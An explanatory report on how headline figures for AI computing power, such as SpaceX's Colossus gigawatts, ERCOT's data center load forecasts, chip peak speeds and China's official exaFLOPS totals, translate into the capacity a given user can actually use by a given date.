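# From headline to deployable: correcting claims about AI capability, computing power and safety resources

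## What separates a headline figure from a deployable value

Companies, governments and research institutes describe the state of artificial intelligence largely through published figures, such as a data center's gigawatts, the number of chips a company owns, a model's test score, the share of computing power a laboratory promises to safety research, and the number of people it employs in that research. Forecasters and regulators rely on these figures. Each is a nominal amount in a unit its publisher chose. The capability or resources someone can use on a given day are often less than the figure suggests, and occasionally more.

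The rocket company SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, reported a "Nameplate Compute Draw" of 1.0 gigawatt (one billion watts) as of 31 March 2026 in its *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its stock-market listing. SpaceX calculated this figure by multiplying the number of graphics processors in its data centers by the power each one draws. The company says the figure does not represent actual consumption or utilization, and that it excludes cooling, lighting and distribution losses.

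Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much computation SpaceX can put into training its next Grok model by the end of the year. The gigawatt figure is only a starting point. In May 2026 Anthropic, a rival developer, agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, the older of SpaceX's two main sites in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a page in the research institute's directory of data centers, estimates the site's computing equipment at 340 megawatts. At the newer site, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor use the chips alongside SpaceX's own AI unit, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. By October SpaceX's AI revenue came mainly from renting capacity to other developers, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). None of this makes the gigawatt figure false, but it counts all the chips SpaceX had installed,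 while the forecaster needs to know how many SpaceX can use for Grok.

A *headline figure* is the nominal amount that a publisher states in public, in the unit it chose. A *deployable value* is the part of that amount that a named user can apply to a named purpose by a named date. Each step in converting a headline figure to a deployable value multiplies the figure by a ratio called a *conversion factor*.

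A deployable value can be estimated only for a specific user, purpose and date. In the summer of 2026, the deployable value of Colossus 1 was its full capacity for Anthropic and zero for SpaceX's Grok team. Those values could reverse at a later date. Anthropic's contract runs through May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*.

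### The units behind the claims

Computing power is measured in two similar-looking units. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. Researchers use FLOP to measure the total work that goes into making a model, while FLOP per second measures speed. The work a cluster does is its speed multiplied by the number of seconds it runs, so a very fast cluster available for one afternoon can do less work than a slow one available for a year.

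An AI chip is a processor that carries out many such operations at once. Most are graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia's H100 is the usual yardstick. A quantity of chips can be expressed in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed in a stated number format. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That is roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ per H100.

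Developers use these chips for training and inference. In training, software adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that let it recognize patterns in data. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers. The same chip can often do either, but it can't be used for training while it is answering customers' questions.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. GPQA Diamond, which SpaceX cites in praise of Grok, is a set of questions that experts wrote and validated. The harness is the software around the model during a test, which controls its tools, memory, prompts and number of attempts. A score reflects both the model and its harness. Staff time is measured in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full working time or the same amount split among several people. Ten researchers who each spend a fifth of their week on safety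 amount to two FTE, though a press release can truthfully report ten researchers.

### Four gaps

The unit gap concerns what the publisher counted. At Colossus 2 in mid-2026, a figure in gigawatts could refer to quite different quantities. Cleanview, a tracker of energy projects, put the generating capacity serving the site at about 1.3 gigawatts in mid-May, based on an estimated 59 gas turbines visible in satellite images. For mid-June, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 946 megawatts of power for computing equipment, including at least about 830 megawatts for the servers that hold the GPUs, and enough cooling for about 850 megawatts. Treating the turbine figure as chip power would overstate chip power by more than half.

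The existence gap concerns whether the claimed resource exists yet. A building can be finished before its chips are running. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2*, an industry newsletter's study of the site from September 2025, notes that GPUs start operating some time after the data center does. Outside checks do not fully solve this problem, because their dates can also be too early. Epoch AI dates construction milestones from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and each date is the earliest at which it expects the site to have reached the milestone.

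Sometimes the person who announces a headline figure also supplies the discount. On SpaceX's second-quarter earnings call, Musk gave a target of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027 but said he did not expect to reach it. He thought the company would have close to 15 if about a quarter of the projects ran late, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*. That implies an existence factor of 0.75, even though Musk had the most reason to round up. The discounted figure still covers power and cooling, not chips. On the same call, he put computing capacity at the end of 2027 closer to ten gigawatts than to five, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. The 20-gigawatt headline is therefore roughly double the computing capacity he forecast.

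Access means that a particular user is permitted to use a capability or resource for a particular purpose. It depends on contracts, internal budgets, security rules and law. Lack of access alone can make a resource undeployable for a user. For example, the chips in Colossus 1 exist and run well, but their owner's own model team is not permitted to use them.

The performance gap remains. It is the difference between what a resource could yield at its rated best and what it yields in use. Chips sit idle while they wait for data or for other chips, and they break. Engineers measure part of this shortfall with model FLOP utilization, the arithmetic a model needs divided by the arithmetic the chips could do at peak in the same time. For a benchmark score, the corresponding measure is how well the model does on a customer's own work with the customer's tools. For a headcount, it is how much research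 the staff produce in their working hours.

### The product, and an invented example

Put together, the steps form a product:

D = H × f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

Here H is the headline figure, D is the deployable value and each f is a conversion factor. The factors must cover all four gaps. A gap that does not arise gets a factor of 1, and a gap with several causes can have several factors. Because the factors multiply, mild discounts compound into a severe one. For example, four factors of 0.8 leave 41% of the headline figure.

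In an invented example, a developer named Larkspur announces a "50-megawatt AI cluster". The question is how much of it Larkspur's safety team can use to train monitoring models on 31 December. The 50 megawatts cover the whole site, including the fifth that goes to cooling and other overhead. Each chip, with its share of the server, draws 2 kilowatts, so one megawatt of site power can power 400 chips.

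| Gap | Question | Factor | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (headline) | | | 50 megawatts |
| Unit | How many chips does a megawatt of site power feed? | 400 chips per megawatt | 20,000 chips |
| Existence | What share of them runs on 31 December? | 0.6 | 12,000 chips |
| Access | What share may the safety team use for this work? | 0.1 | 1,200 chips |
| Performance | What share of peak speed goes into the training job? | 0.35 | the equivalent of 420 chips at peak |

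At a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, the team has 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP per month. This is 2.1% of the fully built cluster's theoretical capacity, although nobody at Larkspur has lied.

The deployable value depends heavily on the user, the purpose and the date. Suppose the sales division wants the cluster for inference the following June, when all the chips are running. If the division is allowed to use 70% of them and gets 20% of peak speed from each when serving customers, it has the equivalent of 2,800 chips at peak speed. That is nearly seven times the previous result, from the same headline figure.

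Each factor has to describe what is left after the step before it. Suppose Larkspur guarantees the safety team 2,000 chips whatever happens, a tenth of the planned cluster. If only 12,000 chips are running on 31 December, the team has one sixth of them, and using a factor of 0.1 would count the delay twice. Multiplying the factors also assumes that each correction is proportional, which is a safer assumption for chips than for test scores. A model that loses a tenth of its score in a plainer harness on easy tasks may lose nearly all of it on hard ones, so a ratio from one set of tasks does not carry over to the other. The factors are usually estimates with wide margins, and how to combine those margins is part of the broader question of how to estimate corrections.

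A factor can exceed 1. SpaceX's nameplate draw leaves out cooling and overhead, so converting it to the electricity a site needs with every chip at full draw takes a factor above 1. A factor also exceeds 1 when a resource has grown since its owner last reported on it.

### Misread, out of date, inflated

People tend to say that a number "was wrong" for three quite different situations, and each calls for a different correction.

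A correct nominal figure can mislead readers who skip its definition. The gigawatt figure in SpaceX's prospectus can mislead in this way, although the company states what it includes and excludes. Converting the figure to a deployable value solves the problem, and readers have no reason to distrust the company.

A figure can also be correct for its date but outdated by the time someone quotes it. SpaceX's nameplate capacity was 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March 2026 and 1.4 at the end of June, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026). Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reports that it had reached 1.7 by 30 September, up from 0.6 a year earlier. An analyst who used the March figure for the end of September would need to multiply it by 1.7 before applying any discount for access or performance. When capacity grows this fast, automatically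 discounting every headline figure will sometimes lower an estimate that should be raised.

The remaining case is inflation by the publisher, which takes more evidence to establish. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational as the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would be upgraded to 1.5 gigawatts in April, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online*. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 239 megawatts of computing equipment on 13 January and 490 in early April, and projects that it will reach 1.5 gigawatts in the first quarter of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, also from January, relied on satellite images that suggested 350 megawatts of cooling.

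Epoch AI's figures are estimates, and an outside observer can miss equipment. But SpaceX's prospectus gives 1.0 gigawatt for both Memphis sites together at the end of March, ten weeks after Musk claimed a gigawatt for one of them. He may have meant some other quantity, such as the power the finished site would have. That would explain the number, but "already operational" would still be wrong. On Epoch AI's estimate, the existence factor for the claim was about 0.24. By mid-June, with 946 megawatts in place, the claim was close to true. A claim counts as inflated if it didn't match the facts on its date, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

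### Nameplate and output in electricity

The electricity industry has long made this kind of conversion, and SpaceX borrowed the word "nameplate" from it. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) defines the terms in *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?*. Nameplate capacity is the manufacturer's figure for the most a generator can produce within its design thermal limits. Net summer and net winter capacity, usually determined by performance tests, are the loads the generator can support at the point where it connects to the grid. The capacity factor is actual output over a period divided by the maximum possible output in that period.

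Converting nameplate capacity to average output makes a large difference. In 2015 American wind farms averaged a capacity factor of 32.5% and nuclear plants more than 92%, according to EIA averages in NMPP Energy's *Understanding energy capacity and capacity factor*. At those rates, a 500-megawatt wind farm delivers about 163 megawatts on average and a 500-megawatt nuclear plant more than 460. Both nameplate figures are correct, but the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Gigawatts Aren't All Created Equal* accuses the EIA of misleading policymakers "not by intent, but by omission" when it reports new wind and solar projects by nameplate capacity alone. The complaint is that policymakers will misread the figures, not that the figures are inflated.

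Even a power plant's capacity factor depends on which capacity rating is used to calculate it, as IEEE's reference entry *Capacity factor* makes explicit. The EIA bases its published capacity factors on summer capacity. The Department of Energy explains that thermal plants can usually produce more in winter, when their cooling water is colder. A plant that runs at full output in January can therefore exceed 100% of its summer rating. At the other extreme, a plant built to cover rare peaks may use more electricity than it generates over a month spent mostly on standby.

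The right correction factor depends as much on what the figure will be used for as on the machine. Gas plants can be available more than 90% of the time when operators run them steadily, but efficient combined-cycle gas plants averaged just under 60% of capacity in 2024 because, as Lesser (2025) notes, many of them serve as backup and meet peak demand. Someone estimating the year's electricity supply should use the 60% figure, while a grid operator who needs to know whether a plant will start on a cold evening should use its availability.

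## Announced data centers and powered capacity

Engineers can estimate a power plant's output from decades of operating records. Comparable records for data centers are short, but Texas has begun to collect them. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages the state's main power grid and reviews large customers' requests to connect. In 2025 it compared how much power earlier customers had requested with how much they were using, and calculated factors for converting requested power into expected use.

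### From announcement to running chips

A data center project usually passes through six stages, and a figure in gigawatts means something different at each one.

| Stage | What has happened | What a gigawatt figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A company has named a site or a total | The size it intends to build |
| Requested from the grid | The developer has asked a utility for a connection | The most power it wants permission to draw |
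| Contracted | The developer and the utility have signed an agreement | The most power the utility has agreed to supply, often rising in steps |
| Under construction | Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment are going up | The design capacity |
| Energized | The site may take power and has begun to do so | Permitted or measured demand |
| Filled with chips | Servers are installed and running | The power that computing equipment uses |

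The order can vary. A developer may start building before it has signed an agreement, and a site with its own gas turbines may run chips before the grid connection is ready. Grid records leave out the power such a site generates for itself.

Facility power is everything the site draws, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. IT power is the part that reaches the servers, storage and networking equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. At a PUE of 1.25, a site drawing 100 megawatts has 80 megawatts for IT equipment. A grid request is for facility power, because the grid has to supply the cooling too. An announcement can use either measure, so the reader has to check which.

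### ERCOT's 2025 correction

ERCOT needed a correction because Texas had changed what counted as evidence of future demand. A 2023 state law, House Bill 5066, required the Public Utility Commission of Texas to consider demand from customers who had not yet signed a connection agreement. Under ERCOT rules that followed in January 2025, a utility can support a planned load (a customer's demand) with a signed agreement, a credible outside forecast, or a letter from one of its officers attesting to the load. ERCOT has to accept these officer letters in its transmission planning.

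Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025) told ERCOT's board in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* that utilities expected data centers to add 77,965 megawatts by 2030, up from 29,614 in the previous year's forecast. The number of loads backed by officer letters rose from 92 to 281. Some of that increase may reflect better coverage, since 17 utilities answered ERCOT's survey, up from seven. Altogether, the utilities' figures implied a peak demand of 218 gigawatts in 2031, compared with a Texas record of 85.5 at the time of the forecast.

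ERCOT had already included demand of this kind in a supply report without correcting it. For summer 2026, the report gave a reserve margin (the surplus of expected supply over expected demand) of minus 6.2% in the hour when demand is highest after subtracting wind and solar output. By that projection, Texas would run short of power, but the grid met a new record demand of 91,134 megawatts in July 2026 (ERCOT, 2026).

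For the correction, ERCOT looked at loads whose promised dates had passed. Of the officer-letter load due in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025. Data centers due between 2022 and 2024 drew 49.8% of the load they had requested. New large loads of all kinds from those three years started service about 220 days late on average.

Haesler (2025), in *2025 RTP Load Update*, worked through the case of a data center that has requested 100 megawatts and has only an officer letter behind it:

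100 MW × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 MW

The existence factor, 0.554, is the share of promised load that was in service. The second factor, 0.498, adjusts for data centers drawing less power than they requested. The result is still facility power, so at a PUE of 1.25, it would leave about 22 megawatts for IT equipment.

ERCOT produced three versions of the correction in 2025, and they treat the same project quite differently.

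| Version | Signed contract, 100 MW data center | Officer letter, 100 MW data center | Delay added to the promised date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted forecast, April | 49.8 MW | 27.6 MW | 180 days |
| Transmission planning, June | 100 MW | 27.6 MW | None |
| Fee revenue forecast, April | 49.8% of the energy | About 10% of the energy | 365 days |

The April forecast served mainly to judge whether Texas would have enough generation. For transmission planning, the regulator approved the June version, which counts every contracted load at 100% and drops the delay. It put 2031 demand at 150 to 156 gigawatts, about 30% below the utilities' total. ERCOT applied the steepest discount in the version used to forecast income from the fee that funds it. That version counts officer-letter energy at 20% instead of 55.4%, which leaves about 10% for a data center if the two discounts compound as they do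 elsewhere. Vegas and colleagues wanted a conservative base for funding, because the budget will fall short if it counts on customers who never arrive. A transmission planner has reason to assume higher demand, because a customer with a signed contract may use all the power it contracted for.

The 27.6% figure is less certain than its precision implies. ERCOT measured the 55.4% in February 2025, only two months after the last of those loads was due. A project due in October 2024 and delayed by the average 220 days would have counted as missing. So the factor mixes delay with cancellation, and the April version, which also moves every project back by 180 days, counts some of the delay twice.

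The two percentages may also overlap. Vegas and colleagues did not specify in their presentation whether the 49.8% covers only data centers that had opened or also those that had not. If it covers only open ones, multiplying the two percentages is correct. If it also covers unopened ones, the 49.8% already includes much of what the 55.4% measures, and the estimate for a 100-megawatt request should be closer to 50 megawatts than to 28.

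Half-used data centers may also fill up later. An operator that installs servers in phases will draw much less power than it requested in the first year, but perhaps close to the full amount in the third. The factor is therefore better suited to forecasting demand around the opening date than five years later. The projects behind these numbers also date from 2022 to 2024, before most of the current queue existed. ERCOT said it could update the factors as more new load came into service.

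### Why the queue does not give a realization rate

By spring 2026 customers had requested far more power than Texas had ever used. ERCOT (2026) gave this breakdown in its April bulletin, for loads that customers want connected by 2033:

| Status in the queue | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 |
| Study requirements met | 22 |
| Approved to energize but not operating | 3.2 |
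| Observed energized | 5.9 |
| Total | 445.8 |

Most of the queue isn't due yet, so dividing 5.9 by 445.8 doesn't show that only 1.3% of requested data centers get built. A request made last month for power in 2031, for example, lowers that percentage even though the project isn't late. The website lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* does the same division with slightly earlier figures and calls the result "a 0.9% funnel from request to reality".

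If ten 100-megawatt projects are planned, with one due at the end of each year from 2025 to 2034, and all open on time, two will be running at the start of 2027. The queue ratio will then be 20%, but the realization rate will be 100%.

New requests also lower the queue ratio, even when no project is delayed. Early in 2026, ERCOT received 137 new submissions totaling about 140 gigawatts by 2036, according to its *March TAC Report* (2026). Adding 140 gigawatts to a 300-gigawatt queue cuts the ratio by almost a third, even if the same servers are still running.

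A realization rate has to compare like with like:

realization rate at date *t* = capacity in service at *t*, from projects due by *t* ÷ capacity requested by *t* in those same projects

The list of projects has to come from before the due date. Today's queue leaves out customers who have already cancelled, so using it makes the rate too high. ERCOT's 55.4% has the right kind of denominator, load that was due in 2024.

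A narrower ratio from the same records, the share of approved capacity that customers are using, is more useful than the 1.3%. By July 2026 ERCOT had approved 9,456 megawatts to energize, and it observed a peak of 4,370 megawatts from those loads that month, or 46%. In March the figures were 3,883 out of 9,042, or 43%. This ratio doesn't measure how many requests will reach approval, and some approved sites may have years left in their schedules.

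The "observed" 4,370 megawatts is the sum of each customer's highest demand in July, whenever in the month it occurred, so the customers may never have drawn that much at once. The 5.9 gigawatts in the April table is the sum of each customer's highest demand on record. On that more generous measure, about 65% of approved capacity was operating in April.

### Two ways to correct the 2026 forecast

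On 15 April 2026 ERCOT filed a preliminary forecast of 367,790 megawatts of peak demand in 2032. Sinha (2026), in *ERCOT sees surge in power demand by 2030s amid data center growth*, reported that 111,318 megawatts of this was the base forecast, which covers economic growth, electric vehicles, rooftop solar and large loads already connected. The other 70%, about 256,000 megawatts, came from planned medium and large loads that the utilities had reported, most of them data centers.

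Past construction rates give a rough check on that number. To reach it, peak demand would have to grow by about 45 gigawatts a year between 2026 and 2032. Texas added a little over 27 gigawatts of gas generation in five years during a building boom in the early 2000s, and almost 25 gigawatts of wind and solar nameplate capacity in the three years before April 2025. Some data centers will bring their own generators, which also have to be built.

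ERCOT itself said the forecast was likely too high. In May it offered the regulator two corrections, described in its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026). The first was a new realization rate. Of the data centers and cryptocurrency mines that utilities had reported in 2025, ERCOT would measure how many of those due to energize by 1 March 2026 had done so. The second would replace the utilities' list with the results of a new sorting process named Batch Zero.

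ERCOT's Batch Zero covers projects of 75 megawatts or more and sorts them by maturity. Base Load consists of fully studied projects that will receive all the power they asked for. For Studied Load, ERCOT will first work out how much of the requested power the grid can reliably serve. Excluded Load consists of projects that have not advanced far enough and must wait for a later batch.

ERCOT recommended the sorting partly because it would produce a transmission plan that ERCOT could act on, and partly because the industry had examined the sorting's criteria more closely. According to ERCOT's June bulletin (ERCOT, 2026), the regulator agreed on 18 June and directed ERCOT to base the adjusted forecast on the Base Load number, which commissioners said would ground planning in actual numbers.

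A realization rate applies one average to every project, so a half-built campus with a signed contract gets the same discount as a speculative request with no studies. Sorting avoids this by assessing each project. But a Base Load classification reflects a project's progress and permission, not how much electricity the site will use. If data centers went on drawing half of what they request, counting Base Load in full would overstate their demand by a factor of two. The method also counts Excluded Load as zero, which understates demand if some of those projects get built by 2032, as they presumably will. Nobody can yet tell which error is larger. Sorting projects and then applying a separate realization rate to each class would work better than either correction alone, but ERCOT can measure those rates only after enough of the sorted projects have reached their planned start dates.

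The adjusted forecast was due in mid-August. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers in the connection process, and ERCOT did not issue the classifications due four days later, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. In September it issued conditional ones. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the totals:

| Class | Projects | Gigawatts |
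|---|---|---|
| Base Load | 204 | 66.4 |
| Studied Load | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded Load | 373 | 302.2 |

Base Load is about 13% of the power that customers requested. The first two classes total 194.3 gigawatts, nearly double the roughly 100 gigawatts that ERCOT had expected to qualify in June. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports a preliminary total of 191.8 gigawatts for the same 362 projects. It also reports an ERCOT vice president's warning that customers were disputing their classifications and the numbers would change.

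Adding 66.4 gigawatts of Base Load to the base forecast of 111.3 gives a rough estimate of 178 gigawatts for the adjusted 2032 forecast, less than half the preliminary figure. This is probably somewhat high, since the base forecast already includes operating large loads and Base Load may include some of them too. If the new data centers drew only 49.8% of the power they requested, the total would be about 144 gigawatts. In late July, before the sorting, Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT*, reported that record demand was set to double by 2032. Doubling the July record would give about 182 gigawatts.

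In late November ERCOT was still verifying which projects were eligible for Batch Zero, so the Base Load total on which the forecast depends remained provisional. ERCOT is due to report on 10 December. Meanwhile, a widely shared story claimed that Texas had lifted its freeze on more than 1,800 data center projects. The National Law Review points out that the state had resumed issuing environmental permits, while the separate pause on grid connections apparently continued. The 1,800 figure was a count of requests in ERCOT's queue, about a tenth of which were not for data centers.

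### One developer's 5.7 gigawatts

With the classifications, readers can break down a single company's headline figure. Galaxy Digital, a digital-asset company that also develops data centers, advertises a Texas pipeline of more than 5.7 gigawatts. *Galaxy Provides Update on ERCOT Batch Zero Large Load Classifications* lists the projects that make up that total.

Two phases of Galaxy's Helios campus, of 800 and 830 megawatts, are Base Load and make up 28% of the pipeline. Three more projects, totaling 2,600 megawatts, are Studied Load, so ERCOT may grant them less power than Galaxy requested. Galaxy submitted one of these, the 700-megawatt Caspian project, as Base Load, but ERCOT reclassified it as Studied Load. The remaining 1,500 megawatts consist of another request at Helios, which is still going through ERCOT's process, and a new campus that Galaxy describes as having "the potential for"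 500 megawatts.

Base Load status doesn't mean a project is operating, either. Galaxy expects the 830-megawatt phase to energize in 2028, so its existence factor at the end of 2026 is zero, even though ERCOT has approved it and the company says it is on schedule. That phase is no more useful than the campus that is only a possibility to someone who needs computing power next year, but it should count for much more in a forecast of Texas demand in 2030.

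### Checks on paper and from above

ERCOT's audit checks whether developers' statements about their projects are true. KERA News reports that by September ERCOT had sent requests for information to 231 of the large customers in Batch Zero. Developers have to show that a project is ready to build, for example with a lease or deed and permits. ERCOT will remove a project if the developer made a materially false statement or fails to respond in time. A separate survey, sent to 461 data centers including medium-sized ones, asks roughly 130 questions on topics such as ownership, water and on-site power. ERCOT will keep each company's survey answers confidential, so outsiders will see totals but not the evidence for any one site.

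These documents can show that a developer controls land and has permission to build, but not how many servers are in the building. To estimate that, outside observers such as Epoch AI combine permits and company disclosures with satellite images. The cooling equipment is often the most informative thing in the images.

An analyst can estimate a data center's power capacity from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. The chillers and fans that remove this heat usually stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. The analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units, and multiplies by the heat each can remove. This gives an upper limit on the IT power the site can run continuously. Permits and disclosures show how much power is available from the grid and on-site generators, which sets a second limit. The lower of the two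 is the most the servers can draw. Dividing it by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power, gives an estimate of how many chips the site could hold.

Developers may install cooling months before the servers arrive, so an estimate based on a correct count of chillers can still overstate the computing on site. This may explain the disagreement over SpaceX's Colossus 2 in January 2026, when the cooling capacity visible in satellite images was 46% greater than Epoch AI's estimate for the computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that by mid-June cooling, rather than electricity supply, limited how much computing the site could run, and that the servers were close to that limit.

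The last step, converting megawatts to a number of chips, requires knowing which chips are inside, which satellite images don't show. If each chip and its share of the server drew 2 kilowatts, the 830 megawatts of servers at Colossus 2 would hold 415,000 chips. With the same images and permits, a draw of 1.5 kilowatts would mean about 553,000 chips, a third more.

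## Installed chips and useful computation

After establishing which chips a site holds, an analyst converts them into a computing speed. Manufacturers publish several peak speeds for the same chip, and the highest can be eight times the lowest.

### Number formats and sparsity

A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits. FP16 uses 16 bits for a number with a fractional part, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. BF16, a common format for training, also uses 16 bits but covers a wider range of values with less precision than FP16. With fewer bits, the chip has less data to move and needs smaller circuits for each multiplication, so halving the number of bits roughly doubles the peak speed. However, using fewer bits also makes rounding coarser. FP4 can represent at most 16 different values, which is too few for some parts of a model.

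Sparsity can double the figure again. Nvidia's recent data center chips can skip half of the multiplications if two of every four neighboring weights (the model's parameters) are zero. Unlike a "dense" figure, a peak figure "with sparsity" counts the skipped operations. Developers rarely train models with this pattern of zeros, so the dense figure is the right one for training.

Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an Epoch AI analysis, list dense FP16 peaks for the leading chips. Doubling them gives the other columns here, in trillions of operations per second (teraFLOPS):

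| Chip | FP16, dense | FP8, dense | FP4, dense | Lowest-precision format, with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,980 | not supported | 3,960 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 18,000 |

A company with 1,000 B200s can therefore claim 2.25 or 18 exaFLOPS (10¹⁸ operations per second), and both are correct. In practice, chips don't reach even the dense figure. In trials that Blablová and Rahman cite, H100s reached 70–75% of their 16-bit peak on large matrix multiplications, the operation they do best.

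### Counting in H100-equivalents

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter's 2026 attempt to count the AI chips available to Chinese companies, uses Epoch AI's formula for H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

The 8-bit speed can be for FP8 or INT8, a format for whole numbers, because some chips lack FP8. On this scale, an Nvidia A100 from 2020 counts as about 0.32 H100-equivalents, a B200 as about 2.5 and Huawei's Ascend 910B as about 0.34. China's estimated 600,000 Ascend 910Bs therefore come to 202,000 H100-equivalents. Using peak FP16 speeds instead would raise each 910B to 0.38 and the total to 228,000.

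Trusting the specifications can cause a larger error. ChinaTalk counts Huawei's newer Ascend 910C as 0.77 of an H100, close to what its rated speed implies. But Blablová and Rahman cite tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance. At that rate, the 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count would equal 390,000 H100s instead of 499,000.

The H100-equivalent is least informative as a unit for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. The H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed but unusually high memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which it counts as 224,000 H100-equivalents. It notes that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running models for users.

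A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so a single user's request needs about one operation per byte read. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory unless it processes roughly 300 requests at once, reusing each weight for all of them.

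A chip with the same bandwidth as an H100 and 15% of its arithmetic capacity would reach its arithmetic limit at about 45 simultaneous requests. Below that number, it would generate text as fast as an H100, and an H20, with its higher bandwidth, would be faster. This calculation leaves out the memory each conversation needs for its own history, which makes bandwidth matter even more.

If each H20 counted as one H100 for serving models, ChinaTalk's total for China would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. The 2.8 million figure is a better guide to how much training Chinese companies could do than to how many users they could serve.

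### China's official 1,590 exaFLOPS

China's government publishes a national total for "intelligent computing power", meaning computing capacity for AI. Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, said it reached 1,590 exaFLOPS in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). The figure doesn't specify a number format, so it could represent very different numbers of chips. It equals 1.6 million H100-equivalents when divided by the H100's dense FP16 peak, or 0.8 million when divided by its dense FP8 peak.

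A later report on 2025 by the National Data Administration, another government body, gives the same quantity as 1.59 million petaFLOPS and labels it FP16, according to Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*. That rules out the FP8 reading. But the label doesn't show whether the peaks are dense or sparse, and counting FP16 with sparsity would also bring the total down to 0.8 million.

Older official figures are in a different unit. China had 280 exaFLOPS of total computing power at the end of 2024, including 90 for AI, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) labels the 280 as FP32, a 32-bit format in which AI chips are much slower. A few months later the Digital China Summit (2025) reported 748 exaFLOPS of AI computing power for the first quarter of 2025. China can hardly have increased its AI computing power eightfold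 in three months, so the ministry had almost certainly changed formats. The same announcement put the 748 at 35% of all computing power, implying a total of about 2,100 exaFLOPS, but the percentage probably came from the old FP32 series.

The later figures are more consistent. Gu (2025), in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, reported 788 exaFLOPS for the end of June 2025. The National Bureau of Statistics' *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026) gave 2,185 exaFLOPS at FP16 for the end of June 2026, up 177% from a year earlier. That growth rate matches the two totals, so the 788 figure was probably also at FP16. However, the Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the head of a national data institute gave 2,400 exaFLOPS for the same date in 2026, so official figures for the same date can differ by about 10%.

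Mixing units can produce much larger errors. In April 2026, after the official total had reached 1,882 exaFLOPS, The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the national capacity with the Top500 list of supercomputers, on which China's fastest known system scored below 0.1 exaFLOPS. The Top500 ranks single machines by their measured speed on 64-bit arithmetic, while the national figure adds up the peak 16-bit speeds of chips across the country. Most of the factor of 6,000 seems to come from that difference, so it is weak evidence of how much computing power China has hidden.

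### Counting China's chips two ways

ChinaTalk's first estimate, based on supply, adds up the chips that Chinese companies bought, smuggled, made or rented, using company filings and Epoch AI's data where possible. For smuggled and rented chips, it uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random thousands of times and records the range of totals.

| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
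|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A single news report can change the smuggling estimate substantially. News of an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000.

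Chips in China account for about 1.8 million of ChinaTalk's total, which is the figure to compare with the government's 1.6 million. If the official statistics leave out smuggled chips, the comparable figure is about 1.4 million. The two counts are close either way, which is some evidence that the government used dense peaks. If it had used sparse peaks, the official total would come to less than half of ChinaTalk's.

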